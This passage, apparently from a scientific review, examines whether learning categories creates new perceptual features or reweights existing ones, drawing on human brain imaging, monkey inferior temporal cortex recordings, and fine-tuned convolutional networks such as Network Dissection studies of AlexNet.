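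A larger difference at the boundary is evidence against a uniform stretch, which would lengthen every step along the dimension by the same factor. Gain could still produce it if several channels encode the dimension together and each covers only part of the range. Suppose that four images form a series with the boundary in the middle, and that one channel's response rises by 1 between the first and second image, another's between the second and third, and a third channel's between the third and fourth. All three steps have length 1. Doubling the gain of the middle channel lengthens the middle step to 2 and leaves the others unchanged.

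Researchers can predict the effects of gain more precisely in hearing, because auditory cortex is partly organized by frequency. If learning raises the gain on high frequencies, the effect should appear in areas that already prefer them. Luthra, Razin and colleagues (2026) used this layout to test for gain after five days of training on invented "alien" sounds, in *Category learning drives cortical attentional gain to diagnostic dimensions of perceptual information*.

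Every sound contained three chirps in a low frequency band and, at the same time, three in a high band. The chirps in one band shared an underlying pitch pattern that identified the alien, while those in the other followed no common pattern. The high band was informative for two of the four aliens and the low band for the other two. Both bands always contained similar amounts of complex sound, so the alien couldn't be identified by which frequencies were loud or busy. Overall loudness varied separately and indicated whether the alien was big or small.

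Ninety-five people trained on both identity and size, and another 20 learned only to judge size. From the first group, Luthra and colleagues scanned those who reached at least 75% accuracy on identity and analysed 49 of them. By the fifth day, these experts averaged 95.5% accuracy when choosing between two aliens. With new sounds and four aliens to choose from, they had improved from 68.5% to 87.7%.

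The researchers first played simple tones in the scanner to find which frequencies each small region of a person's auditory cortex preferred. When the experts identified aliens, regions that preferred one frequency band responded more when that band was informative than when the other band was. Much of this effect remained when the experts judged size, for which the bands were irrelevant. People who had trained only on size showed very little of the effect.

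The experts also did a separate task in which they deliberately listened to tones in one band and ignored those in the other. In several areas towards the outer side of auditory cortex, this produced a pattern of activity similar but not identical to the one produced by learning. This similarity is the best reason to describe the change as attentional gain.

Luthra and colleagues scanned people only after training, and the size-only group had heard far fewer alien sounds, which makes it harder to tell what caused the change. The change may also not have been lasting, because the experts alternated between identity and size judgements in the scanner and attention could have carried over from one block to the next. The researchers think this is unlikely because the size task was hard and the identity patterns didn't help with it. Each measurement also combined the activity of very many neurons,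 so a larger total could come from stronger responses or from more neurons responding.

However, higher gain on a frequency band would not have been enough to identify the aliens, because two of them shared an informative band. The experts also had to distinguish the pitch patterns within it. The brain data show where learning increased the response, but not whether the experts recognised those patterns with old features or new ones.

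### Attention as gain in convolutional networks

In a network, an experimenter can change gain directly without changing the weights. *Perceptual Expertise and Attention*, a 2024 preprint, did this with two copies of VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network. One copy, which the preprint calls the scene expert, was trained on ImageNet. The other, the face expert, was trained to tell 2,622 people apart by their faces. The researchers replaced each network's last layer with new binary classifiers that decided whether an image contained a face or a scene.

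On ordinary images, each network did better in its own field. The scene expert detected scenes with 97.6% accuracy, compared with 79.6% for the face expert. On faces, the face expert scored 94% and the scene expert 80%. When images were superimposed, for example a face on a landscape, accuracy fell sharply. Both networks scored about 48% on scenes, close to chance because half the images contained the target. On faces, the face expert scored 64.4% and the scene expert 36.2%.

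They then added attention as follows.

1. They measured how strongly each unit preferred faces or scenes.
2. They chose a target, such as faces, and one layer of the network.
3. In that layer, they made the ReLU function steeper for units that preferred the target, so the same input produced a larger response. They made it shallower for units that preferred the other category.
4. They tested the network on the superimposed images again, then repeated the procedure for other layers.

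A steeper ReLU increases a unit's gain, multiplying its response without changing what makes it respond, although units in later layers may then respond differently. Performance did not improve significantly when the preferences were shuffled among units, so the benefit depended on amplifying the right units.

| Network | Change in detecting scenes | Change in detecting faces |
|---|---|---|
| Scene expert | Up 15–35%, depending on the layer | Up 3–15% |
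| Face expert | Inconsistent, sometimes down | Up 15–20% |

According to the preprint's abstract, the largest gains were 35% for scenes and 15% for faces, and attention helped only within a network's domain of expertise. The claim about expertise is too strong for the scene expert, which also improved at detecting faces, but it fits the face expert better.

The researchers attribute the difference to tuning. In most layers, units that preferred scenes did so more strongly in the scene expert, and units that preferred faces did so more strongly in the face expert. Gain multiplies a unit's existing preference. If a unit responds at 1.0 to faces and 0.2 to scenes, doubling its response increases the difference from 0.8 to 1.6. If it responds at 0.6 and 0.5, doubling increases the difference only from 0.1 to 0.2. Amplifying face units in the scene expert strengthened their tuning in the chosen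 layer, but the improvement did not reach higher layers.

If attention helps only where training has already produced suitable tuning, gain cannot explain how expertise begins. A novice who attended to the same things as an expert would benefit less. Connolly's account, in which learners find a useful pattern of attention by chance, would work only for features they already detect well.

In *Feature saliency and feedback information interactively impact visual category learning*, Hammer, Sloutsky and Grill-Spector (2015) found a similar limit in people. Participants learned which of three features, such as limb shape or horn thickness, divided invented creatures into two subspecies. When the differences were obvious, people learned about equally well from clear and from moderately ambiguous feedback. When the differences were subtle, people given clear feedback learned more slowly but eventually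 reached the same level, while ambiguous feedback impaired learning considerably. Hammer and colleagues suggest that learners in this last condition had to attend to the right feature to become sensitive to it, but could hardly find it until they were sensitive to it.

The network experiment is weaker evidence for such a limit than the paper's abstract implies. The researchers set each unit's gain according to its measured preference, so strongly tuned units received larger changes by design. They also trained the two networks separately on different images. Neither was fine-tuned from the other, so the experiment compares two kinds of tuning without showing how either could develop from a general base model.

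A useful comparison for a fine-tuned bird model would be a copy of the base model with its original weights fixed, where only one multiplier per channel and a new readout are trained. If this copy performed as well as the fully fine-tuned model, rescaling the existing channels would be enough for the task. The rescaling might still produce features at later layers that are new by the linear standard, as in the exactly-one example.

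## Whether trained people and monkeys form new features

Learning by a new readout or a change in gain works only if the learner already has the features that a category needs. In *The development of features in object concepts*, Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut (1998) argue that people often lack these features and create them as they learn to categorise. They distinguish fixed space learning, in which existing features can represent the new category, from flexible space learning, in which existing features can't.

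### The argument for flexible features

Schyns and colleagues present a dilemma for any theory with a fixed set of features. If the features are fairly high-level, like the 36 geometric elements from which one theory of object recognition builds every object, some categories will depend on differences that no combination of the elements captures, and nobody could learn those categories. If the features are as small as pixels, combinations of them can describe any category, but the description misses what the members have in common. For example, a list of all the pixel patterns that wrens can produce would include every wing bar, but nothing in the list would represent a wing bar as a single feature.

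Schyns and colleagues draw much of their evidence from experiments by Schyns and Murphy with "Martian rocks", lumpy three-dimensional shapes with no obvious parts. Rocks in the same category shared a few neighbouring lumps and were otherwise random. Before training, people disagreed about how to divide the rocks into parts. After learning the categories, they tended to outline the shared lumps, even where creases in the surface suggested different divisions. Schyns and colleagues think attention could explain this only if people had an implausibly large number of ready-made features, one for every group of lumps an experimenter might choose.

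That argument is weaker if the visual system spreads each feature over many cells. A different weighted sum of the same few hundred responses can pick out each group of lumps, so no single cell has to be tuned to that group beforehand. Cortical responses in monkeys that had never learned letters already supported readouts for 20 letters and eight letter pairs. The outlining task also asked people to mark the parts they thought were relevant, and someone who had only learned which lumps mattered could do that without seeing the rock any differently.

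In their commentary *Finding the Pope in the pizza*, Hummel and Kellman (1998) asked what it means to say that a new feature can't be derived from old ones. The answer affects what counts as evidence for a new feature. For example, a logical rule can pick out birds with exactly one of two markings, but a weighted sum of the markings can't. Theories with fixed features usually allow logical combinations, so they can accommodate this category without a new feature, although it would need one if only weighted sums were allowed. An experiment could therefore show that people form a feature that no weighted sum of old ones can produce, without refuting the theories that Schyns and colleagues had in mind.

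Perruchet and Vinter (1998) accepted that people create features but denied that they need category labels to do so. They considered new features a by-product of attending to incoming information. Folstein's experiment with cartoon creatures fits this view, since people learned which wings went with which heads while judging only whether the pictures were centred.

### Fusing parts and separating dimensions

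If a category depends on several parts, people might learn to detect them as one unit. Goldstone (2000) tested this in five experiments in *Unitization during category learning*. Some participants could categorise an object by checking one part, while others had to check five. All five matter when, for example, one category contains an object with parts A, B, C, D and E, and each object in the other category differs from it in one part, which could be any of the five. The five-part task became much easier with practice. The one-part task didn't improve in the same way, and neither did five-part tasks whose parts could not fuse into a unit.

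In the fifth experiment, Goldstone tested whether practice only made people faster at checking five old features by comparing their response times with the predictions of a model that combines evidence from separately perceived components. If someone detects any given part within half a second on 90% of trials, and the five detections are independent, all five will finish within half a second on only 0.9⁵ of trials, or about 59%. After prolonged practice, people responded faster than the model allowed.

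This is good evidence against five independent checks, but old features can also work together. If the five detections tend to be fast or slow on the same trials, all of them could finish within half a second on as many as 90% of trials. Evidence from the parts could also add up before the person has fully identified any of them.

The task also does not require a new feature by the linear standard. If an object gets one point for each correct part, only the complete object scores more than 4.5. A weighted sum with a threshold can therefore detect the complete object, though it cannot detect the exactly-one category. Goldstone's participants may well have acquired a detector for the whole object, but that detector could be a readout of parts they already saw.

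Differentiation works in the opposite direction. Hendrickson describes an experiment from Goldstone's 1994 study that used 16 squares, in four sizes and four brightnesses. One group learned to sort the squares by size and another by brightness, with eight squares in each category. Both groups then judged whether two squares were identical. The group that had sorted by size improved most at telling the second size from the third, where the category boundary lay, and the group that had sorted by brightness improved most between the second and third brightness.

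Both groups had practised on the same squares, so exposure alone can't explain the difference. According to Schyns and colleagues, people also became more sensitive to differences within a category along the relevant dimension, and in one case less sensitive along the irrelevant one. But everyone could see size and brightness before training. A higher gain on the channels that cover the middle of the range would sharpen the boundary without adding a feature.

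Learning categories also does not reliably produce this sharpening. Livingston, Andrews and Harnad (1998), in *Categorical Perception Effects Induced by Category Learning*, found no such effect with stimuli that varied on one dimension. With more complex stimuli, members of the same category came to seem more alike, but members of different categories did not come to seem more different.

### What earlier experience contributes

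People may need new features for a completely unfamiliar kind of object but not for new members of a kind they know well. Collins and Behrmann (2020) compared these cases in *Exemplar learning reveals the representational origins of expert category perception*. Thirteen white participants learned to recognise unfamiliar East Asian faces, which belonged to a familiar category but left room for improvement because they were of another race. Another 24 people learned to recognise YUFOs, computer-generated objects that don't resemble faces.

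The experiment took 26 days:

1. Over two days, participants rated the similarity of every pair in a set of 60 pictures, two for each of 30 faces or 30 YUFOs. The scale ran from 1 (clearly different objects) to 7 (clearly the same object).
2. For ten days, they practised recognising four of the 30. On each of 240 daily trials, they saw one of the four briefly and then had to find it among four pictures taken from other angles.
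3. They repeated the ratings.
4. They practised for ten more days with four different faces or objects, then gave a final set of ratings.

Both groups started at about the same level and improved by similar amounts, but their ratings changed differently. During the first ten days, the trained faces moved away from the other faces about twice as far as the untrained faces did. Training on four YUFOs made nearly all the YUFOs seem more distinct, and the trained ones only slightly more so than the rest. During the second ten days, the trained faces continued to separate, while the YUFOs did not change further on average.

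The changes to the faces were also more local. Faces that had looked similar before training separated more than those that had already looked different, whereas the YUFOs separated about equally whatever their original similarity. Stretching a whole dimension should normally have the opposite effect, because it adds the most distance between things that already differ a lot on it. The rating scale may explain part of this result, since two faces already rated "clearly different" could not be rated any further apart. But the YUFO ratings had a similar spread at the start and the same upper limit, and did not show the pattern.

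Collins and Behrmann then estimated how many dimensions were needed to describe each set of ratings. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction that accounts for the most variation, then the one that accounts for the next most, and so on. For the faces, the share of variation that each component explained hardly changed. For the YUFOs, the first component explained about twice as much after ten days of training as before, so fewer components could describe the ratings.

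Collins and Behrmann conclude that the face group probably reweighted dimensions it had acquired long ago, while the YUFO group had to extract new ones and discard those that didn't help. The second half of this conclusion goes beyond the data. A new feature unrelated to the old ones would ordinarily add a dimension, but the YUFO ratings lost some. Reweighting alone can produce that loss. If ten uncorrelated dimensions vary equally, the first component explains 10% of the variation. Tripling the strength of one dimension multiplies its variance by nine, so it then explains 9/18, or half. They themselves suggest that people may have concentrated on one or two parts of a YUFO, such as its "hat".

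People may also have rated such strange objects inconsistently at first, and random variation spreads over many components. The experiment had no group that rated YUFOs repeatedly without training, so it can't show how much of the change came from getting used to the objects and the scale. It is still good evidence that experience with a category affects later learning. If the same holds for vision models, a model already trained on many birds might need less rearranging to learn a new species than one trained on few.

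### Greebles, cars and the fusiform face area

The fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain, responds more strongly to faces than to most other things. In 1999, Gauthier and colleagues used brain imaging and reported that its response to Greebles, the invented creatures described earlier, increased as people became expert at recognising them. They later reported stronger responses to cars in car experts and to birds in bird experts. In their view, the area supports skill at telling similar things apart, and it responds strongly to faces because that is where most people get the most practice.

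Others think the area is specialised for faces and responds to Greebles because they look a little like faces. A study led by Brants supported this, finding that the response to Greebles was related to their similarity to faces but not to expertise.

Resemblance to faces can't explain every effect of training, because people who train differently on the same objects show different changes. In *Beyond Shape*, Wong, Palmeri and colleagues (2009) taught one group to tell individual Ziggerins apart and another to sort the same invented objects into broad classes. Learning to recognise individuals increased activity in part of the right fusiform gyrus, the fold of cortex that contains the face area. Wong, Folstein and Gauthier (2012) found that the training effects they measured also depended on the task people did during the test, which may be one reason studies disagree.

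The location of the changes also varies widely. *How learning might strengthen existing visual object representations in human object-selective cortex* (Brants et al., 2016) lists studies that found effects of learning in the face area, next to it, in cortex that responds to objects in general, and across much of the visual system.

Either side of this dispute could be right without any new features having formed. If the face area helps car experts recognise cars, they may be applying old features, or an old way of combining them, to a new category. A stronger response could also come from an increase in gain. Even if a new detector for headlights had formed, it would be hard to identify in a scan, because each measurement combines the activity of a great many cells.

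### Whether training strengthens old patterns

*Discrimination Training Alters Object Representations in Human Extrastriate Cortex* (Op de Beeck, Baker and colleagues, 2006) examined patterns of activity across the cortex instead of the strength of one area's response. People practised telling apart members of a new class of objects, and the brain's pattern of response to that class changed. The study did not measure differences between the responses to individual objects before training, so it doesn't show whether the brain could already distinguish them.

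Brants and colleagues scanned 12 women before and after training with three kinds of invented object, called smoothies, spikies and cubies, each with two subclasses. Each woman learned to sort one kind into its subclasses and to tell members of a second kind apart, and had no training on the third. After training, activity in object-selective cortex carried more information about the distinctions the women had practised.

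The important test was whether activity patterns from before training could help interpret those from afterwards. For example, before training, one subclass of smoothies might produce slightly more activity than the other at location A and slightly less at location B. If learning strengthens this pattern, both differences grow, and a rule based on the old scans works better on the new ones. If learning creates a separate difference at location C, the new scans contain more information, but the old rule works no better because it gives C no weight.

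Brants and colleagues found that the old patterns generalised to the new scans, and their simulations showed that strengthening an existing pattern could produce this result. They concluded that learning under these conditions did not create truly novel representations. Of the human experiments on new features, this one is the most similar to comparing a network before and after fine-tuning, because it tests whether earlier measurements predict later ones in the same people.

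Brants and colleagues detected no changes elsewhere in the brain, but with 12 participants they could easily have missed small ones. A new detector could also form among cells that already had a similar preference, and it would look like a stronger version of the old pattern in the scan.

Training can produce larger changes in young animals. In *Factors determining where category-selective areas emerge in visual cortex*, Op de Beeck, Pillet and Ritchie describe an experiment in which young monkeys developed patches of cortex selective for the trained stimuli after eight months of training. The patches seemed to appear in similar places in monkeys that had learned the same stimuli. Op de Beeck and colleagues argue that such areas develop where the cortex is already somewhat selective for the stimulus's properties. A new specialised area may therefore start from existing features, even if it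 ends up very different from anything the animal had before.

### Selectivity in monkey cortex

Electrodes can record from much smaller groups of cells than a scanner can distinguish. Many studies have found that cells in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) become more selective for objects a monkey has learned, but several have found little or no change.

In one experiment, monkeys practised with shapes that always appeared at the same orientation. Their IT cells later distinguished the shapes better at that orientation than at others. IT cortex also distinguished familiar pictures better than new ones, although the monkeys hadn't been explicitly trained on either. Both comparisons were within the same animals, so differences between individuals can't explain them. The results suggest that exposure alone can sharpen responses.

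Cells can become more selective without an increase in gain. In 2002, Baker and colleagues trained monkeys to respond to particular combinations of features. IT cells became better at distinguishing the learned objects but did not fire more overall. Higher gain would have multiplied all of a cell's responses by the same amount and made it fire more, so these cells had changed their relative responses to different objects, which is called retuning in networks.

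Retuning can come from reweighting at an earlier stage. Suzuki and Tanaka (2011), in *Development of monotonic neuronal tuning in the monkey inferotemporal cortex*, recorded from IT after monkeys had practised distinguishing similar artificial shapes, and compared these recordings with others from a different stage of training. They reported that long practice led to monotonic tuning, in which a cell's response rises or falls steadily along a series of shapes. Suppose three input cells each respond to just one of three shapes in a series. A cell that adds their responses with weights of 1, 2 and 3 will respond at strengths 1, 2 and 3 as the shape changes. The cell may never have responded that way before, but a linear readout of its inputs could already have produced the same response.

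Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026), in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, measured these changes on a larger scale. Three monkeys learned to identify eight objects, including an elephant, a chair and a car, in 800 computer-generated images that varied the objects' position, size, angle and background. The monkeys' d′, a measure of how well they told the objects apart, rose from 0.50 to 2.82, and they also did well on 640 new images.

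The researchers then recorded from IT in these monkeys and in three others that had learned only to keep their eyes still. During the recordings, both groups looked at the images without having to identify anything. Each comparison in the table uses 159 recording sites per group.

| Measure | Untrained monkeys | Trained monkeys | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical site's selectivity for objects | 0.029 | 0.048 | 63% |
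| Grouping of images by object | 0.079 | 0.112 | 41% |
| Linear readout of object identity (d′) | 2.70 | 3.31 | 23% |

All three increases are clear, but they don't show that training made a new distinction possible. With enough recording sites, a linear readout of the untrained monkeys' IT could match the trained monkeys' actual performance. The readout from trained IT needed about half as many sites to reach the same level. By the linear standard, the features needed to tell these eight objects apart were already present in untrained IT, and the trained monkeys had them in a form that was easier to use.

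Sörensen and colleagues conclude that IT changes moderately and that most learning happens downstream of it. In the McGovern Institute's *How visual learning happens in the brain* (2026), DiCarlo explains why a brain might work this way: "You wouldn't want your whole visual system to become an elephant detector". Some downstream change would be needed in any case, because even a monkey with perfect features would have to learn how to use them to choose the correct answer.

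The changes in IT were partly specific to the trained objects, but they extended beyond object identity. Sörensen and colleagues compared one trained monkey with one untrained monkey on ten objects that neither had learned. The trained monkey's advantage was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance, compared with 48% for the trained objects. In the main comparison, IT in trained monkeys also carried 20% to 50% more information about an object's position, size and distance from the centre of the image, which the monkeys had never had to report. Eight detectors that each responded only to the presence of one object would not explain this extra information.

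Because the researchers compared different animals, the trained monkeys might have had better IT responses from the start. A statistical test that allowed for variation between individuals still favoured an effect of training on all three measures, although only narrowly for the grouping of images. Each group had only three monkeys, so recordings from the same animals before and after training would be more convincing.

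### Fine-tuned networks as models of the monkeys

Sörensen and colleagues also asked whether ordinary fine-tuning would produce similar changes. They started with 13 convolutional networks pretrained on large image collections and found the layer in each that best predicted the responses of untrained IT. They dropped two because they could not match the layer's units to the recording sites. They then fine-tuned all the weights of the other 11 on the monkeys' 800 images, using different training procedures and settings to make 660 models. Of these, 208 identified new images about as well as the trained monkeys.

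The researchers compared each model's IT-like layer before and after fine-tuning, using the measures in the table. The change in selectivity matched the monkey data in 80% of the 208 models, the change in grouping in 61%, and the change in readout accuracy in 36%. Fifty-nine models matched on all three. These models also best predicted how much information about position and size increased, although the researchers had not used that information to select them.

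According to the McGovern Institute, most of the changes that allowed the model to learn occurred outside the IT-like layer. Full fine-tuning can therefore leave an intermediate layer only modestly changed, even though it lets every weight change. The match between the networks and the monkeys doesn't mean that monkeys learn by gradient descent, the error-correcting procedure that trained the networks. Neuroscientists generally consider that procedure biologically implausible.

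In the 59 models, views of the same object stayed about as tightly grouped as before training, whereas they spread out in models that matched fewer of the monkey measures. A model could match the monkeys' increase in selectivity without matching the other two changes, so greater selectivity at individual sites does not reliably indicate how the whole population has changed.

None of the three measures can show whether the IT-like layer gained new features, because strengthening existing responses to the trained objects could also make units more selective, group the images better and improve a readout from a limited number of units. In networks, unlike in these monkeys, researchers can measure the same units on the same images before and after training. A regression from the old responses to the new ones in the 59 models that best match the monkeys could therefore show whether reweighting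 is enough to explain the changes in IT.

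## What individual units detect before and after retraining

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, tracked individual units during fine-tuning in AlexNet, an early eight-layer convolutional network. One copy had learned to name objects in ImageNet photographs, and another to name scenes, such as pastures and corrals, from the Places365 collection. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy on the other's task. In both cases, slightly more than half of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer matched the same concept before and after fine-tuning.

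The criterion for matching a unit to a concept determines whether a before-and-after comparison of units directly measures how much a network reuses existing features and how much it forms new ones.

### How Network Dissection labels a unit

The method compares a unit's responses to images with labels that people have already added to those images. Zhou and colleagues merged several labelled image collections into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so Broden records which part of a photograph is dog and which is grass. A unit gets its label in five steps.

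1. The network processes every image in Broden, and the researchers record the unit's activation map, which shows how strongly it responds at each location.
2. They find the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations.
3. They enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the regions where the unit exceeds that level.
4. For every concept, they compare the marked regions with the labelled ones across all the images. The score is called intersection over union (IoU), and it equals the area where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the area where at least one of the two is true.
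5. The unit gets the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

A perfect match would score 1, so 0.04 is a low threshold. If a unit is active over 0.5% of the total image area and dogs cover 1% of it, the unit reaches 0.04 for "dog" when about 12% of its active area falls on dogs. That is about twelve times the overlap expected by chance. The maximum possible score is also low for common things. If sky covers 10% of the area, a unit that responds only to sky can score at most 0.05, because it is active over only 0.5%. Zhou and colleagues found that moving the cut-off changed how many units counted as detectors, but not which networks had more of them.

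To check the labels, online raters looked at the image patches that activated a unit most and voted on whether a label described most of them. For the last convolutional layer, 71% of the votes on the automatic labels were positive, compared with 91% for descriptions that people had written. For the first layer, only 37% of the votes on the automatic labels were positive. Some disagreements were about what kind of thing a unit detects. For example, raters called one unit a window detector, while the method matched it to a chequered texture.

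A unit can also detect something Broden has no label for. If fine-tuning on birds produced a detector for the pale stripe over a sparrow's eye, the method would probably miss it or label it as something broader.

### Units that changed their label

When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the object network on scenes, 139 of the 256 units (54%) still detected the same concept. When they fine-tuned the scene network on objects, 135 (53%) did. The fine-tuned networks trained faster than networks trained from scratch and became almost as accurate, which the researchers attribute to reused features.

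Some changes are easy to understand. In the network retrained from objects to scenes, two units that had detected dogs came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. In the network retrained from scenes to objects, several units became dog detectors, because many ImageNet classes are dog breeds. One switched from "hair" to "dog" early in training. A stranger case is unit 15 of the first network, which initially detected white dogs. During fine-tuning, its best match became "white", then "crystalline", and finally "waterfall".

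Zhou and colleagues took the 117 units whose concepts changed during retraining from objects to scenes and grouped them by what the old and new concepts had in common.

| Resemblance between old and new concept | Units |
|---|---|
| Similar shape | 47 |
| Similar texture | 31 |
| Similar colour | 18 |
| Similar type of object | 13 |
| No clear resemblance | 8 |

By this count, 109 of the 117 units kept some visual property while their label changed. That favours reuse, but it is hard to know by how much without a comparison to concepts paired at random, which might also often share a shape, texture or colour.

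The count of changed units is also an imprecise measure of change. The method labels each unit only with its best-matching concept, so a small shift can change the label. A unit that scores 0.06 for dogs and 0.05 for horses becomes a horse detector if training lowers the dog score by 0.01 and raises the horse score by the same amount. Conversely, a unit could narrow from dogs in general to poodles and still count as unchanged. What a unit detects can also change during training on a single task. In a network trained from scratch on scenes, two units detected roads before they came to detect cars and aeroplanes. Working out how many of the 117 changes came from the new task would require knowing how many labels would have changed with further training on the old one.

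Zhou and colleagues' own rotation test raises a more basic difficulty. They replaced the 256 responses with 256 random mixtures of them, chosen so that no information was lost. The number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Yet when they retrained the layers above, a scene network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated responses and 51.9% with the original ones. So training, unlike random mixing, tends to line units up with things people can name, but units can gain or lose these labels without any change in the information their layer holds.

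The fine-tuning experiment did not test the effect of removing units either, so it can't show whether the network used its waterfall unit to recognise waterfalls. Freiesleben makes the same criticism of single-unit labels in general.

Unit 15 is probably best described as retuned, because it kept a preference for white things but lost its preference for dogs. A response to waterfalls might be a weighted sum of whiteness, vertical streaks and other properties that the layer already encoded, in which case it would not be new by the linear standard. The labels can't be used to tell, because each describes a single unit, and the question is whether a combination of all 256 units could have produced the response before retraining.

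### Face units in networks that never learned faces

A network can contain units that respond most strongly to a category before it is trained on that category. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this for faces in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*. They took five networks trained on ImageNet, where they say human faces had been masked or blurred. They froze every layer except the last and trained that one to tell faces from objects. All five networks classified more than 97% of new images correctly.

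The networks also made some of the same mistakes as people. Turning faces upside down lowered the networks' accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, but turning objects upside down did not. They classified 13% to 20% of pictures of face-like objects, such as food arranged to resemble a face, as faces, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary objects.

Between 10% and 20% of the units that feed the last layer had responses that correlated with correct face judgements. Zhao and colleagues had frozen the weights of those units, so the units must already have responded that way before the last layer was retrained to use their responses. Their statement that the networks' internal representations became attuned to upright faces during this training therefore can't be true of these units. This is the clearest example here of an old feature serving a new category, because the features could not change.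 Telling faces from objects is easy, but the researchers also retrained the last layer to recognise 1,000 different people, and conclude that object-trained features can support that as well.

Transfer from faces to other categories bears on the dispute about the fusiform face area. If the expertise hypothesis is right, and the machinery for faces serves expertise of any kind, then a network trained to tell faces apart should be a good starting point for learning to tell cars or birds apart. Kanwisher, Gupta and Dobs (2023), in *CNNs reveal the computational implausibility of the expertise hypothesis*, report that networks trained on objects in general were a better starting point for expert discrimination than networks trained on faces.

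Learning faces seems to make a network's features more specialised. This could be because the network gains features useful only for faces, or because it loses features needed for cars. Poor transfer from faces to cars is equally compatible with both explanations, so it doesn't show that face training creates new features.

In *Are Face and Object Recognition Independent?*, Wang, Gauthier and Cottrell (2016) argue for the opposite view using a much smaller model. Its early stages are fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex, and only one hidden layer and the readout learn. They built 256 networks, one for each participant in an earlier study. They gave a network more hidden units if its participant had a better memory for faces, and more varied examples of butterflies, cars and leaves if the participant reported more experience with objects. Each network first learned to recognise individual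 faces, then learned butterfly species, leaf species and car models alongside the faces.

In the earlier study, skill with faces hardly predicted skill with objects among people who had little experience with the objects. Among the most experienced people, the two skills shared 59% of their variation. The networks showed the same trend. In Wang and colleagues' explanation, learning individual faces spreads them apart in the hidden layer, and the same transformation spreads out individual cars. The trend disappeared when the networks only had to tell cars from leaves and butterflies.

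These results conflict less than their titles suggest, and a sceptic about the expertise hypothesis can accept both. Wang and colleagues show that faces and cars can share one layer of learned features, whereas Kanwisher and colleagues compare kinds of earlier training and find that general objects give the best start. An abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events* (2025) reports that networks trained to make fine distinctions relied very little on the arrangement of parts when recognising objects, and more when recognising faces.

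None of this shows whether people's own face features are specialised. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) compared six networks with the judgements of 864 people, who arranged pairs of faces by how different they looked. The networks had the same architecture but learned different tasks, including naming objects, identifying faces and reconstructing images. All six predicted people's judgements about equally well on randomly chosen computer-generated faces seen from the front. The researchers then searched for pairs of faces on which the networks disagreed. The object-trained network predicted people's judgements of these pairs better than one trained to identify synthetic faces, although no network fully explained the judgements.

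The ranking changed on a random selection of photorealistic faces, where a network trained to identify people in real photographs outperformed all five others. Object features therefore seem to capture much of what people see in faces, but not everything they see in realistic ones. The networks were trained separately, so the comparison can't show whether fine-tuning an object network would add what is missing.

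### Single letters

Letters are a useful contrast to faces because nobody could have evolved a specialised system for them. In *General object-based features account for letter perception* (2022), Janini, Hamblin and colleagues asked whether readers acquire special letter features or reuse general ones. They used two tasks to measure how similar people find the 26 lowercase letters. In one, 222 people searched for the odd letter among five copies of another, which takes longer when the letters look alike. In the other, 517 people decided whether each letter was a given target, and they took longer to reject letters that looked more like the target.

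The researchers compared these similarities with those in two copies of AlexNet, one trained on ImageNet objects and the other only on letters. The object-trained network matched people better in both tasks from the third layer to the seventh. Its best layer correlated with the search results at 0.69. The search data had a reliability of 0.89, so the network left some of the pattern unexplained.

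They then tried to improve the match by adding experience with letters.

- They fine-tuned the object network on letters, either alone or mixed with objects. This rearranged the letters in its later layers. Depending on the task, the match with people stayed about the same or got worse.
- They attached a new five-layer branch to one of the object network's first five layers and trained only the branch on letters. They did this for each of the five layers. The match got steadily worse between the start of a branch and its end.
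- They kept only the features of the object network that already preferred letters to objects, which made up between 3% and 22% of each layer. These matched people no better than the same number of features that didn't prefer letters.

The last result gives reason to doubt that expertise can be found in selective units. Units that preferred letters existed before the network had learned any letters, and they predicted how people see letters no better than units chosen at random from the rest.

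By the linear standard, the object network already had letter identity as a feature. A linear readout could tell two letters apart, across fonts and sizes, with 95% to 97% accuracy in layers three to seven (chance is 50%). Janini and colleagues therefore suggest that learning letters mainly builds a readout. They also predict that learning changes only the gain in the brain's word-sensitive region, making the response to each letter larger without changing its pattern.

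Janini and colleagues have weaker evidence about people than about the network. If letter training makes a network less like a person, the network may have learned letters unnaturally, and a child might still form letter features of another kind. Guo and colleagues' work with faces also gives reason for caution, because networks that look equally good on one set of images can differ on another, and their ranking can change. Still, the simple account that readers use features they already had does better than every alternative Janini and colleagues tried.

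### Words

Janini and colleagues restrict their claim to single letters. They acknowledge that readers may form special features for combinations of letters, and networks that learn whole words provide some support for this idea.

In *Emergence of a compositional neural code for written words*, Hannagan, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional network on pictures and then retrained it to recognise written words. A small set of its units came to specialise in reading, and disabling them specifically impaired the network's reading. The fine-tuning experiment with AlexNet lacked this causal test. The result shows that the network relied on those units to read, but not that they detected anything new.

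Agrawal and Dehaene (2024), in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, traced how such units work. They first trained CORnet-Z, a network with layers named after areas of the visual cortex, on 1,000 ImageNet categories. They then added 1,000 words as further categories and retrained all the weights on photographs and words together. They repeated this retraining with five different starting networks for each of five languages and two pairs of languages. For comparison, "illiterate" copies were trained on photographs for just as long. The literate networks recognised 88% of French words in new fonts, and their accuracy on photographs fell only from 36.8% to 36.4%.

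Agrawal and Dehaene called a unit word-selective if it responded more to words than to faces, houses, bodies and tools by at least three standard deviations. In the layer just before the readout, illiterate networks had 4.2 such units on average and literate ones had 40 to 100.

That increase depends on the threshold, since a unit that moves from 2.9 to 3.1 standard deviations counts as a new word unit. But if the standard deviations are those of each unit's responses, these units must have changed their relative preferences, because a higher gain alone wouldn't move a unit across the threshold. Doubling a unit's output doubles both the difference between its responses to words and faces and the standard deviation.

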